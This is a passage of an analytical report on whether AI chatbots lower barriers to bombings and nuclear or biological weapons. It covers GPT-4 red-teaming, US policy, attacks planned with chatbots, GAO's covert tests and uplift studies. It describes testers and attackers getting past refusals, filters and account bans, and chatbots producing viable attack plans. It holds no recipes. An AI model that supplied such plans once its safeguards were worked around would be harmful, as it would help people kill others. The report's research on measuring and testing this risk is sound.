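No such generator is known, and the scenario leaves out the barriers that have mattered most in practice. One commenter objected that AI cannot teach anyone how to procure materials or conceal the work. But Wentworth's argument doesn't depend on fusion. Nobody can take back information once it has spread. People also want powerful AI mainly for problems that are too complicated for them, where they are least likely to see a danger themselves. Some researchers had hoped that "tool AI", which only does what its user asks and pursues no aims of its own, would be fairly safe, but Wentworth replied that it is only as safe as the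 questions its user asks.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, at first found this too obvious to be worth saying. Nothing is perfectly safe, and he wanted to know how likely the harm was and how bad it would be. Wentworth answered that it matters who has to get safety right. A designer who builds in protection takes one gamble at the start, whereas a design that relies on its users gambles every time someone uses it. Suppose that 1% of requests for new technology conceal a danger that the user misses. Over 500 requests, the chance of at least one miss is

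1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99%

Shah accepted that this was a better argument but thought it too strong, because accident rates have fallen for centuries as people have learned to handle dangerous technology. If the risk started at 1% and halved in each period, the total could never exceed 2%, however long people used AI. The two therefore disagree about whether people learn to prevent accidents faster than AI creates new ways to cause them. Shah's historical evidence applies well to technologies whose accidents are small enough to learn from, but it is less reassuring when the first accident could destroy a city.

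Another commenter, Donald Hobson, pointed out that if 99% of the people who invented the generator saw the danger and stayed silent, the only published designs would come from the 1% who did not see it. A model trained to imitate published text would then write like that 1%. Models still cannot learn from warnings that nobody wrote down, but the argument applies less neatly than it did in 2020 because companies now train models in other ways too.

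Precursor controls, the 1999 law on bomb-making instructions and even the "born classified" rule all depend on somebody recognising the danger. In Wentworth's scenario, the request is innocent and the answer describes what looks like a household appliance, so a filter for weapons questions would probably let both through. Wentworth noted that restricting the AI to trusted users would not be enough, because they might also fail to ask whether the design is dangerous.

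The discovery of nuclear fission is a partial precedent. The chemists in Berlin who split the uranium atom in December 1938 were not looking for a weapon, but physicists in several countries saw the military possibilities within weeks. That suggests experts would not overlook such a danger for long. By then, however, the discovery could not be kept secret, because the chemists had published it in early January.

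Wentworth wanted the AI itself to check whether its answers were safe, the way some table saws stop when the blade touches skin. The researcher Abram Demski suggested it should help only when it had good reason to think the user understood the consequences. Both approaches require a model that can recognise when a peaceful design would make a good weapon, and a weapon-maker would want that same knowledge from it.

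One later commenter thought the story was really about a vulnerable world, since a perfectly obedient AI could produce the same outcome. The commenter proposed limiting what the public can do with such models and not releasing them as open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run.

### Experts test GPT-4

When Wentworth wrote, the worry was still largely confined to philosophers and online forums. In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to look for dangers in GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. More than 50 took part, including experts in chemistry and nuclear risk. Many worked with an early version with few model safeguards, meaning the refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans that an AI company uses against misuse.

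OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report published with the model, has a section on whether GPT-4 could give people the information needed to obtain nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. Testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 made the research faster, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. It could find public but obscure information and explain it to a non-expert, which OpenAI thought would be most useful to people without scientific training. It could also criticise a user's plan for acquiring what they needed, and it gave useful information about equipment and suppliers.

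OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 alone was not enough for proliferation. Information is only one requirement, and the necessary materials and equipment are often hard to get. Many answers, especially the longer ones, were too vague to use, impractical or wrong. The model also repeated popular misconceptions about radioactivity, and its mistakes often sounded persuasive. A beginner using GPT-4 was therefore in much the same position as the beginner in Kenney's study of bomb manuals, who could not tell good recipes from bad ones.

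Comparing GPT-4 with a search engine was a sensible way to start measuring uplift. But OpenAI did not publish the number of questions or the average time saved, and nobody tested whether the answers would help a person complete a real task. How much a few saved hours matter also depends on how long the whole project takes. The Nth Country physicists needed about three person-years, or roughly 6,000 working hours. If a model had saved them five hours on each of 100 questions, it would have shortened their work by about 8%.

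Some of the experts were not very worried. Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*, interviewed Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, who had spent about ten hours testing whether the model was much more dangerous than Google, mostly using a version without the safety features. The detailed, step-by-step answers struck her as slightly new, but she "didn't think it was that scary". Her main subject was how AI might cause accidental wars, not weapons design. John Burden, a Cambridge researcher who was not a tester, doubted that research was the biggest obstacle for someone seeking such weapons, though he was concerned that AI could shorten it.

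They were more worried about what might come next. Ian Stewart of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies thought that connecting such a model to the internet could produce "live shopping lists for weapons". He was more concerned that other companies would release models without OpenAI's safeguards. Burden said "all bets are off" if the unrestricted version of GPT-4 became public, because people could train it further on specialist material.

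These findings describe a model that finished training in August 2022, and much more capable models have since replaced it. A claim that AI adds little to a search engine therefore needs newer evidence.

### The government takes up the question

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general-purpose AI model that performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. One example is "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model with safeguards still counted, which was sensible given Burden's worry about people removing them.

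The order required companies developing such models to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model files from theft, and the results of their safety tests. Until officials settled on a better threshold, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was probably more than GPT-4 had taken. The order also gave the Department of Energy 270 days to plan and, as far as law and funding allowed, introduce tests of whether AI models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. The tests had to work on existing models and on the somewhat better ones expected soon.

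Neither the definition nor the list of tests mentioned conventional explosives. OpenAI had also concentrated on unconventional weapons, and noted only in passing that language models could contribute to conventional ones. This focus makes sense if the aim is to prevent the worst possible attack, but it leaves out conventional explosives, the weapon whose ingredients are easiest to get.

In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons, began testing whether the Claude models made by the AI company Anthropic could give people dangerous nuclear knowledge. A company can hardly do this alone. Most of its staff are not allowed to see restricted data, so they cannot tell a correct answer about weapons design from a plausible mistake, and an official who corrected them would reveal the secret. *The Progressive*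 case had exposed the same difficulty in 1979. Having people with clearances judge the answers solves this problem, but outsiders must then take the results largely on trust, as they still do with the Nth Country Experiment.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty. The law firm Linklaters took this as a sign that he wanted lighter regulation (*New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*). In June 2026 Trump signed a new AI order, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds some of its tasks similar to those in Biden's. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their most advanced models.

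Anthropic's work with the nuclear agency was also voluntary, and it continued after Biden's order ended. It later produced a program, called a classifier, that sorts conversations about nuclear technology into worrying and harmless ones.

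## 2025 and 2026: attacks planned with chatbots, and government tests

More than one case is now known in which a chatbot appears to have discussed planning an attack, according to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. GNET quotes Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government and once wrote that he knew of only one such case anywhere. The attacker in that case was Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill the Queen.

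News that an attacker used AI may mean only that he consulted a chatbot, which investigators can prove from his chat records. It may also mean that the answers helped him prepare the attack faster or made it more likely to succeed, but investigators cannot show that without some idea of what he could have done anyway. Or it may mean that the attack would not have happened without AI, which is nearly impossible to prove for any single case.

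Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 groups try to bomb something, and that 50 would succeed without AI and 60 succeed with it. AI has clearly helped, but most of the successful attacks did not depend on it:

share of successful attacks that needed AI = (60 − 50) / 60 ≈ 17%

Studying the cases individually would not show which ten of the 60 those were. The calculation also leaves out anyone who tried only because a chatbot made the attack seem possible, and it assumes that AI never ruins a plan that would otherwise have worked.

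### Las Vegas and Palm Springs

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a decorated American special forces soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the vehicle exploded. The explosion caused minor injuries to seven people and almost no damage to the hotel. In MPR News' *Man who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used ChatGPT in planning* (2025), the local sheriff, Kevin McMahill, calls the use of generative AI a "game-changer". He knew of no earlier case on American soil of someone using ChatGPT to help build a particular device.

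OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given Livelsberger information already available on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activity, according to Police1. Police had his searches, which leave little doubt that he used the chatbot. It is less clear whether the chatbot made much difference. He had military training, and nearly a week after the explosion officials still did not know exactly what had set it off. Fortune (2025) reports that McMahill thought Livelsberger had probably planned a more damaging attack and that the vehicle's steel sides had absorbed much of the force. In his notes, Livelsberger called the explosion a stunt to wake the country up.

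The attack in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025 was far more destructive. Guy Edward Bartkus detonated a car bomb at a fertility clinic, killing himself, injuring many others and destroying the building, according to the US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI-related harm, lists a CNBC story in which the FBI says the two suspects used an AI chat program to help plan the attack.

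The second suspect, Daniel Park, matters at least as much as the chatbot. Prosecutors alleged that he shipped large quantities of precursors to Bartkus. Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz (2025) add in *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* that he allegedly travelled to California and experimented with the chemicals in Bartkus's garage months before the bombing. Kenney had argued that bomb-makers need practice more than manuals, and according to prosecutors these two had practised. Even without the chatbot, Bartkus would have had precursors, a partner and time to practise.

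Both bombers consulted chatbots, but the one with an alleged accomplice and months of experiments did much more damage. This suggests that a mention of AI in a police statement is a poor guide to how dangerous an attacker was, though two cases can't establish a rule, especially if Livelsberger didn't want to kill many people.

### The other cases

Tech Against Terrorism, which monitors extremists online, found that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025 (McElroy, 2026, *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*). This may be the most serious completed bombing in which AI played a part.

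Several of the other attackers did not use bombs. GNET lists an attempted knife attack on Israeli police officers and a mass stabbing at a school in Finland. Authorities say gunmen used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University that killed two people and wounded six, according to The Insider's *Чат-боты OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI и Google выдали аудиторам Конгресса США сведения*. The attorney general alleges that ChatGPT advised the gunman on his preparations.

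A person can obtain a kitchen knife without technical help, so if AI contributed to the stabbings, it was probably through planning or encouragement. These cases therefore provide little evidence about whether AI makes weapons easier to obtain.

Police stopped other suspects before they could attack. GNET lists a foiled plot in Singapore. According to NDTV's *How Terrorist Groups Are Using AI To Plan Attacks And Make Bombs*, police arrested a 27-year-old Tunisian in May 2026 over an alleged plot against a museum or a Jewish site in Paris, and investigators said AI had helped with the planning. In late August police in Montreal arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly with some use of AI. The only public evidence in arrests like these is often a sentence from the police.

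The Montreal case opens *Tell me how to make a bomb*, an analysis by Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova of the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague. Published on 28 October 2026, it examines twelve violent plots in Europe and North America that AI chatbots supported. It focuses more on operational use, meaning help with preparing or carrying out violence, than on propaganda, which is a much more common use of AI among extremists. The researchers had identified at least eleven plots since the beginning of 2025, so the twelfth is presumably older. They also compare the plots with what experts had predicted, which is useful because many of the predictions concerned biological weapons, drones and driverless vehicles.

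Their choice of regions excludes the Red Fort bombing and everything that armed groups do in Africa and the Middle East. Such a collection can also contain only plots that somebody discovered and in which somebody disclosed the use of AI, so it misses plotters whom police never catch or whose phones they never unlock. The same problem affects the IAEA's database of nuclear trafficking.

The count is also hard to interpret without knowing the total number of plots. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the same countries had 40 plots in the same period and that 30% of people the plotters' age used chatbots for everyday questions. Twelve plots would then involve a chatbot even if it made no difference to any of them. As more people use AI, the number will rise whether or not AI makes attacks easier. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?*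 (2026) describes a sharp increase in documented cases during 2025, which may partly reflect this wider use.

Chatbots are the sort of technology that terrorists tend to adopt, so plotters are likely to use them. Broekaert and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, draw on a theory by the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin, who found that violent extremists favour tools that are cheap, simple, easy to conceal and available off the shelf.

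### What former Boko Haram members described

The most detailed account of how an armed group uses AI is a study of the jihadist movement Boko Haram in Nigeria by Antonia Juelich, a specialist in technology and terrorism. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy published it in July 2026, and it draws on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. According to HSToday's summary of the study, *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, both main factions used several commercial chatbots to help design explosive devices, identify captured equipment, repair weapons, plan attacks and review what went wrong afterwards.

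The former members described an organised system. Foreign operatives linked to Islamic State trained selected commanders of one faction between 2023 and 2025, and one session reportedly brought together 30 to 50 people. Both factions set up units of five to 20 members to question the chatbots, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools themselves, so they put questions through a commander or the unit. Chatbots sometimes refused to help, but the former members regarded refusals as manageable.

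Boko Haram was in a very different position from a lone attacker or Kenney's beginners, who had bad manuals, no practice and nobody to ask. It already had explosives, experienced bomb-makers and territory in which to test a chatbot's advice, so it could discard the bad answers and keep the good ones. If AI helps any kind of bomb-maker, it should help a group like this, but such a group also needs the help least. The conflict has killed about 43,000 people since the early 2000s, the great majority presumably before the group had access to a useful chatbot.

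Former members told Juelich that AI had given them more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. Juelich did not measure the improvement or claim that AI had enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. ASIS International quotes a passage about "complex operations" that would be "impossible with any single enhancement alone", which is hard to reconcile with that disclaimer. The disclaimer deserves more weight because interviews cannot show what the group would have achieved without AI.

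People are also poor judges of why they improved. One former fighter recalled that his group sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60, then learned with AI's help that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. The group might have learned the same lesson from the losses alone. Members of an AI unit, and commanders who had spent money on one, also had reason to believe it was worth having.

Even so, their accounts are hard to dismiss. Juelich had studied the group for almost a decade and had built trust. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told France 24 (*How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, 2026) that the interviews supported what his own work had begun to find. Members of rival factions also described similar training from different foreign contacts, which makes a single shared exaggeration less likely. The evidence is strong that Boko Haram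 used AI for weapons and moderate that AI helped, but the study does not show that any particular attack depended on it.

The study also describes an earlier generation of AI. The interviews ended in mid-2025, and most of the AI use they covered was in 2024. The companies say their safeguards have improved a great deal since then, but the models have also become much more capable, so the findings could now overstate or understate the danger.

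Some of the former members were open to weapons that could cause mass casualties, but they described only conventional ones. None of the public cases from these two years appears to involve AI help with a nuclear or radiological device. CIA Director John Ratcliffe has nevertheless compared terrorists' plans for AI to "digital nuclear weapons", according to NDTV. The comparison seems misleading, because a chatbot can't supply fissile material.

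*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that lack of knowledge has rarely been the only limit on catastrophic terrorism. Some groups have reason to hold back because they depend on local people for recruits and money, and risk losing that support if they kill indiscriminately. Groups willing to take that risk must still overcome material and organisational barriers, and the paper leaves open whether these will be as easy to lower as the knowledge barrier.

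AI companies have another kind of evidence because they can read what people type. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes the company's first description of people using Claude to write software for conventional weapons, including missiles, armed drones and bombs. The cases were in China, Russia and Yemen, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). ABC News reports that the users in Yemen tried to build missiles and failed. Chat logs like these record attempts that never reach the police, but each company can see only its own users' chats.

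### Government investigators try it themselves

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by questioning the chatbots directly. In mid-2026 Tech Against Terrorism sent 27 models more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases and judged 32% of the answers usable, according to DW. A second edition of the test in October covered 162 models and ranked 134 of them. Only two of those ranked passed, both made by Anthropic, according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*.

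The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) went further and tried to produce complete plans. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked it how people could misuse commercial AI to threaten national security and the economy. *Artificial Intelligence*, dated 16 October 2026 and released on 18 November, describes covert tests that GAO investigators ran in spring 2026 on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most-used platforms.

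The investigators posed as ordinary users, and the companies did not know about the tests. In one scenario, the imaginary attacker wanted to kill many people with an IED, and in the other, the attacker wanted to damage the economy by attacking the power grid. GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and tested each platform once.

All four models supplied information that someone could use in an attack, each in less than 12 hours. Two produced plans for a vehicle bomb, and the other two produced plans to attack the grid, one with a drone and one with firearms. Each plan included a specific location, and three included a suggested time to strike. GAO withheld its prompts and did not reveal which company's model produced which plan.

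Every platform at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended an account, but the investigators got past these safeguards in every test. GAO's Kevin Walsh told FedScoop (*Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, 2026) that one company had reviewed more than 300 of the prompts and found that about a third led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and a third to something safer than what the investigators wanted. Walsh replied that "in this case, those safeguards didn't work", because GAO still obtained the information it sought.

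Both descriptions can be true. A safeguard that works 99% of the time will fail about three times in 300 attempts, and an attacker may need only one of those failures. The 297 blocked attempts matter mainly if they lead someone to notice him. In GAO's tests, that seems to have happened too late, if at all. One company suspended an investigator's account after the testing ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, but the auditors could not tell whether that was a safety measure or a fault, according to International Business Times UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

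GAO then checked the plans by doing research, visiting the proposed sites and interviewing experts, and judged them "largely viable". Walsh said in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026) that a bomb squad commander had looked at the instructions for a device and confirmed that it would detonate.

The investigators also found mistakes. One map put roads in the wrong place, and one plan overlooked high walls that would have hidden the target, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). One proposed date did not match any scheduled event. That date must have come from one of the bomb plans, because only they gave exact dates. Yet Walsh told Cybernews that the two platforms in the bomb scenario were free of hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up). He was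 probably referring only to the information about the devices.

These results look more worrying than what Kenney found in the old bomb manuals. The expert he consulted thought that only about one recipe in five or six was sound. At that rate, two recipes picked at random would both be sound only 3% to 4% of the time, yet the device instructions from both platforms apparently passed. Two is a very small sample, and the investigators could keep asking until they were satisfied. Still, errors in the instructions may now protect the public less than they did when people relied on manuals.

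However, nobody at GAO gathered the materials and built a bomb, so the tests did not assess the practical part of the work. Walsh told Cybernews that AI can't go out and buy the materials for someone. GAO also said that the success of a real attack would depend on circumstances beyond the information the platforms had supplied.

### The companies' replies

All four companies replied that they had improved their safeguards since the tests. The investigators had used the consumer models of that spring, which Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. An OpenAI spokesperson said in Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) that GAO had tested an older version of ChatGPT. OpenAI also reran the requests that had produced 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra model, and reported more refusals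 and safer alternatives. It said that three of the original answers had fallen short of its policies and that the newer model refused the requests that had led to them.

That is some evidence of progress, but people adapt their requests to get past safeguards, and replaying old requests doesn't show how well new ones would work. The tests were published about seven months after they were run, and companies now replace their models faster than that, so the objection would also apply to almost any government audit.

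Anthropic objected that the tests captured a single moment, involved too few trials for statistical significance and could not support comparisons between platforms. GAO agreed with all three points, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). One success shows very little about how often a platform fails, and platforms that faced different scenarios can't be ranked.

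The small number of trials is less of a problem for GAO's main conclusion. If investigators had an average chance of q of succeeding on each platform, the chance of four successes out of four would be at most q⁴. For q = 0.2, that is

0.2⁴ = 0.0016

or about one in 600. Even at q = 0.47 it is only about 5%. So for people as skilled and persistent as these investigators, success was probably not a fluke. How often a frightened amateur would succeed is a different question, which GAO did not test.

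Anthropic's most important objection was that GAO had no baseline. The investigators never had a similar team plan the same attacks with ordinary web searches, so they could not measure how much the chatbots helped. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its work. Yet in its summary GAO concedes that the information was not new and presents speed as the main danger, with plans taking "hours, rather than weeks or months". Without the comparison, the weeks or months are an estimate. It may well be a good one, since chatbots gather and organise scattered information quickly, but the Nth Country physicists and the bombers in the Justice Department's 1997 study all worked without chatbots.

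The investigators had assembled the plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI also said the report did not consistently separate these. The distinction matters because an investigator who knows what a workable plan looks like can ask better questions and fill gaps that a beginner would not notice. GAO pointed to its description of its methods and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack.

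Anthropic accepted that a persistent tester can obtain harmful answers from an AI model, WFTV reports. But according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, the company said it could not verify GAO's findings and asked for more detail so that it could reproduce them and strengthen its safeguards. GAO shared findings with the companies on request, ABC News reports, but the public cannot check the parts that were not published.

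The tests show that these chatbots could supply useful plans to skilled people who kept trying. The tests are weaker evidence that the chatbots were more useful than a search engine. Homeland Security News Wire argues that how much the failed safeguards matter depends on the defences behind them, most of which it considers unfinished. One of those defences against a bomb plot is control of precursor chemicals, and the United States has no equivalent of Europe's licensing system for them.

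Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027, has promised that one of its first hearings will be on AI. GAO may also return to the subject, since the chairman of a House subcommittee asked it in March 2026 for a separate review of AI-enabled terrorism, arguing that the challenges of countering it "are not well understood" (House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Pfluger Requests GAO Review of Threats Posed by AI-Enabled Terrorism* (2026)). A review comparing a team that used a chatbot with one that used only a search engine would help settle the argument more than another list of plots would.

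## 2025 and 2026: which AI capabilities would lower the barrier most

GAO's investigators showed that chatbots could help skilled people produce workable plans, but an attacker needs more than a plan. Between September 2025 and January 2026, three groups of specialists published assessments of which steps towards getting a weapon AI could make easier, and for whom.

### Three assessments

The most systematic study is *Revolution or Evolution?* by Bajema and Zarka (2025), which the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) published and the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency funded. They spent a year on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They read the literature, interviewed specialists, sent out a survey of about 150 questions, and then discussed the answers at a workshop. Most of the core nuclear questions drew between 20 and 42 replies. They divided the path to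 a weapon into research, acquisition, production, weaponisation (turning the material into something usable) and delivery, and considered what AI might do at each stage.

Shaw, Williams and colleagues interviewed 32 experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and reported the range of opinions without seeking a consensus. Their paper, *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (2025), mostly examines whether new commercial technology makes existing nuclear arsenals more vulnerable. It leaves out whether AI could help weak groups get a bomb, but one of the three risks it identifies is that nuclear weapons might spread to more states or to terrorists.

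The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, held workshops with VCDNP in 2025 on the theft of nuclear material from civilian sites and the sabotage of those sites. The narrow scope helped because AI developers can discuss site security without the secret information they would need to discuss weapons design. The Forum's *Research Update* (2026) summarises the workshops, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) gives a fuller account.

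All three assessments identify fissile material as the main barrier to a nuclear weapon. Their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because VCDNP published one of them and co-hosted the workshops behind another, and because all three are collections of opinions. Bajema and Zarka usually say that "most respondents" agreed, without saying how many. They also admit that there are few historical cases to learn from, a problem Bunn and Mueller had twenty years earlier.

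### What perfect knowledge can't do

Case Lackner and Kara consider material the main barrier, for much the same reason as the National Academies. A good deal of the information is already public, but the material is guarded. Bajema and Zarka add that AI cannot produce the material.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of obtaining fissile material and, if it does, a 20% chance of doing everything else competently. Its overall chance is

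0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000

An AI model that made the group perfectly competent would raise this to 1 in 1,000, and further advice could not raise it higher.

Suppose another group wants a conventional bomb and has an 80% chance of getting the materials and, like the first group, a 20% chance of competent planning and work. Its overall chance of success is 16%. If AI triples the chance of competent planning and work to 60%, the overall chance also triples, to 48%.

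Tripling competence would also triple the nuclear group's chance, but only from 2 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. That is a gain of 0.04 percentage points, compared with 32 for the other group.

The nuclear case still matters. If a nuclear attack would kill 100,000 people and a conventional bomb ten, the AI model adds an average of 40 deaths per nuclear attempt and 3.2 per conventional one. The two effects would be equal at about a dozen bomb plots for every serious attempt at a nuclear weapon. The real ratio is probably far higher, since Bunn assumed fewer than one nuclear attempt a year and people set off home-made bombs in dozens of countries. On these numbers AI does more harm through ordinary bombs, though a single nuclear attack would reverse that for many years.

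The example also assumes that AI leaves the chance of obtaining material at 1 in 1,000. If AI can raise that chance, it raises the ceiling too. Most of the disagreement about AI and nuclear terrorism is over whether AI can make material easier to obtain.

### States and small groups

Of the three assessments, only Bajema and Zarka's says outright that states have the most to gain. Shaw and colleagues do not say whether states or groups would gain more, and the Forum considered only malicious people attacking civilian sites.

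The multiplication above largely explains the claim. A state with its own nuclear industry might have a 50% chance of producing the material. If AI raised its chance of doing the rest from 60% to 80%, its overall chance would rise from 30% to 40%. That ten-point gain is a hundred times what perfect knowledge could give the terrorist group.

Bajema and Zarka sum up the survey by calling AI "an accelerator, not an equaliser". They give practical reasons why it would help states more than small groups. A state can train or adapt a model on secret data, hire people who understand both AI and weapons, and build whatever the model recommends. A small group has to use public models and commercial software, and needs some expertise to notice when the answers are wrong. The experts they interviewed doubted that anyone who had to ask AI basic technical questions could put the answers into practice.

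Countries that have had nuclear weapons for decades may gain less from AI because they have already refined their designs, and countries with no access to secret data have little to train a specialised model on. The survey's experts expected a larger effect on states newly trying to build a weapon. Even in those states, Bajema and Zarka expect bureaucracy to get in the way, because AI engineers and weapons scientists rarely work in the same institution and may not work well together.

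Boko Haram fits the general view that AI helps those with "existing expertise and resources", since it already had bomb-makers who could test a chatbot's advice. It also shows that a group can have both without being a state. For conventional explosives, AI probably helps experienced groups but not beginners.

### Gathering scattered knowledge into a plan

Experts at the Forum's workshops thought AI would help attackers most in choosing a target and planning the attack. Civilian nuclear operators and their regulators publish a great deal about their sites, partly to be open with the public. This material is too long and technical for most people to make much use of. A model can read all of it quickly and draw conclusions that no single document contains.

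For nuclear weapons, this is the capability most likely to affect the bottleneck soon, because it might help someone steal material. If better planning raised the chance of obtaining material from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, the group's overall chance of success would triple even if its technical skill stayed the same. Perfect technical knowledge could then raise that overall chance to 3 in 1,000. The Frontier Model Forum also worries about convincing false messages to staff, which could help an attacker find or exploit an insider. In Bunn's model, using an insider is the route most likely to work.

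None of this is evidence that theft has become easier. The Forum describes its findings as preliminary and the dangers as theoretical. High-security sites have several independent layers of protection, and a thief would still have to get in physically. According to Case Lackner and Kara, some of the experts were unsure how much was new, because software could already sift large amounts of data before the latest models.

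The Forum suggests that testing and strengthening the sites may make more sense than concentrating on what the models can do. This conclusion suits the Forum's members, which are AI companies, but it does follow from the bottleneck argument, and better site security also stops thieves who don't use AI.

For conventional attacks, the most direct evidence is GAO's covert tests, which had no comparison group. Researchers have run controlled comparisons in biology, where the worry about AI is greatest. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes two early ones. OpenAI tested 100 people and found GPT-4 gave them at most a slight advantage over using the internet, too small to be statistically significant. The research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without a language model.

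Later results are much stronger. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to AI answered about 17% of computer-based biology problems correctly, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet. The study reports that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two percentages is closer to 3.4. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable laboratory plan, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

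The tests differed, so they don't measure a trend precisely, but AI is now very likely better than a search engine at helping a beginner plan technical work. This probably benefits mainly individuals and small groups, because governments already employ people to collect and analyse information. It is the main exception to the rule that the strongest actors gain the most from AI.

### Coaching a novice through practical work

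A beginner with a good plan still has to carry it out, and Bajema and Zarka's experts doubted that AI could help much with that, because so much of the skill is tacit. They thought AI might write down some of what experts know and suggest what to try after a failure, but could not supply dexterity or judgement.

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. One would expect tacit knowledge to matter most in troubleshooting, so perhaps much of it could be written down. But answering a question about a failed experiment differs from helping a beginner who may not know what went wrong or how to describe it.

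In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly by randomly assigning 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025. The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks, on tasks that together modelled a demanding biological procedure. The models' safety classifiers were off, so any failures had little to do with blocked answers.

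Four of the people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of those without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps. In a later analysis of the pooled results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

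This trial is the best available evidence on AI and practical skill, but it is easy to overinterpret. With so few completions, it would probably have missed a true doubling of the success rate. It does make a very large effect unlikely for the models, users and amount of time tested. It also shows how far a model's test scores can exceed what a beginner achieves with its help.

Why the participants failed matters more than the percentages, because a better chatbot might correct bad advice but would not help much with a lack of hands-on practice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the transcripts and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. The 2026 models they checked gave more accurate advice.

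That weakens the most reassuring reading of the trial, but it does not show that novices with a 2026 model would succeed, because the reanalysis involved no new laboratory work. The AI Security Institute had already reported more favourable results for novices with AI in its own laboratory studies. Bajema and Zarka's judgement about practical skill is now much less certain, but nobody has refuted it, and no public trial of a similar size seems to have tested the models of late 2026.

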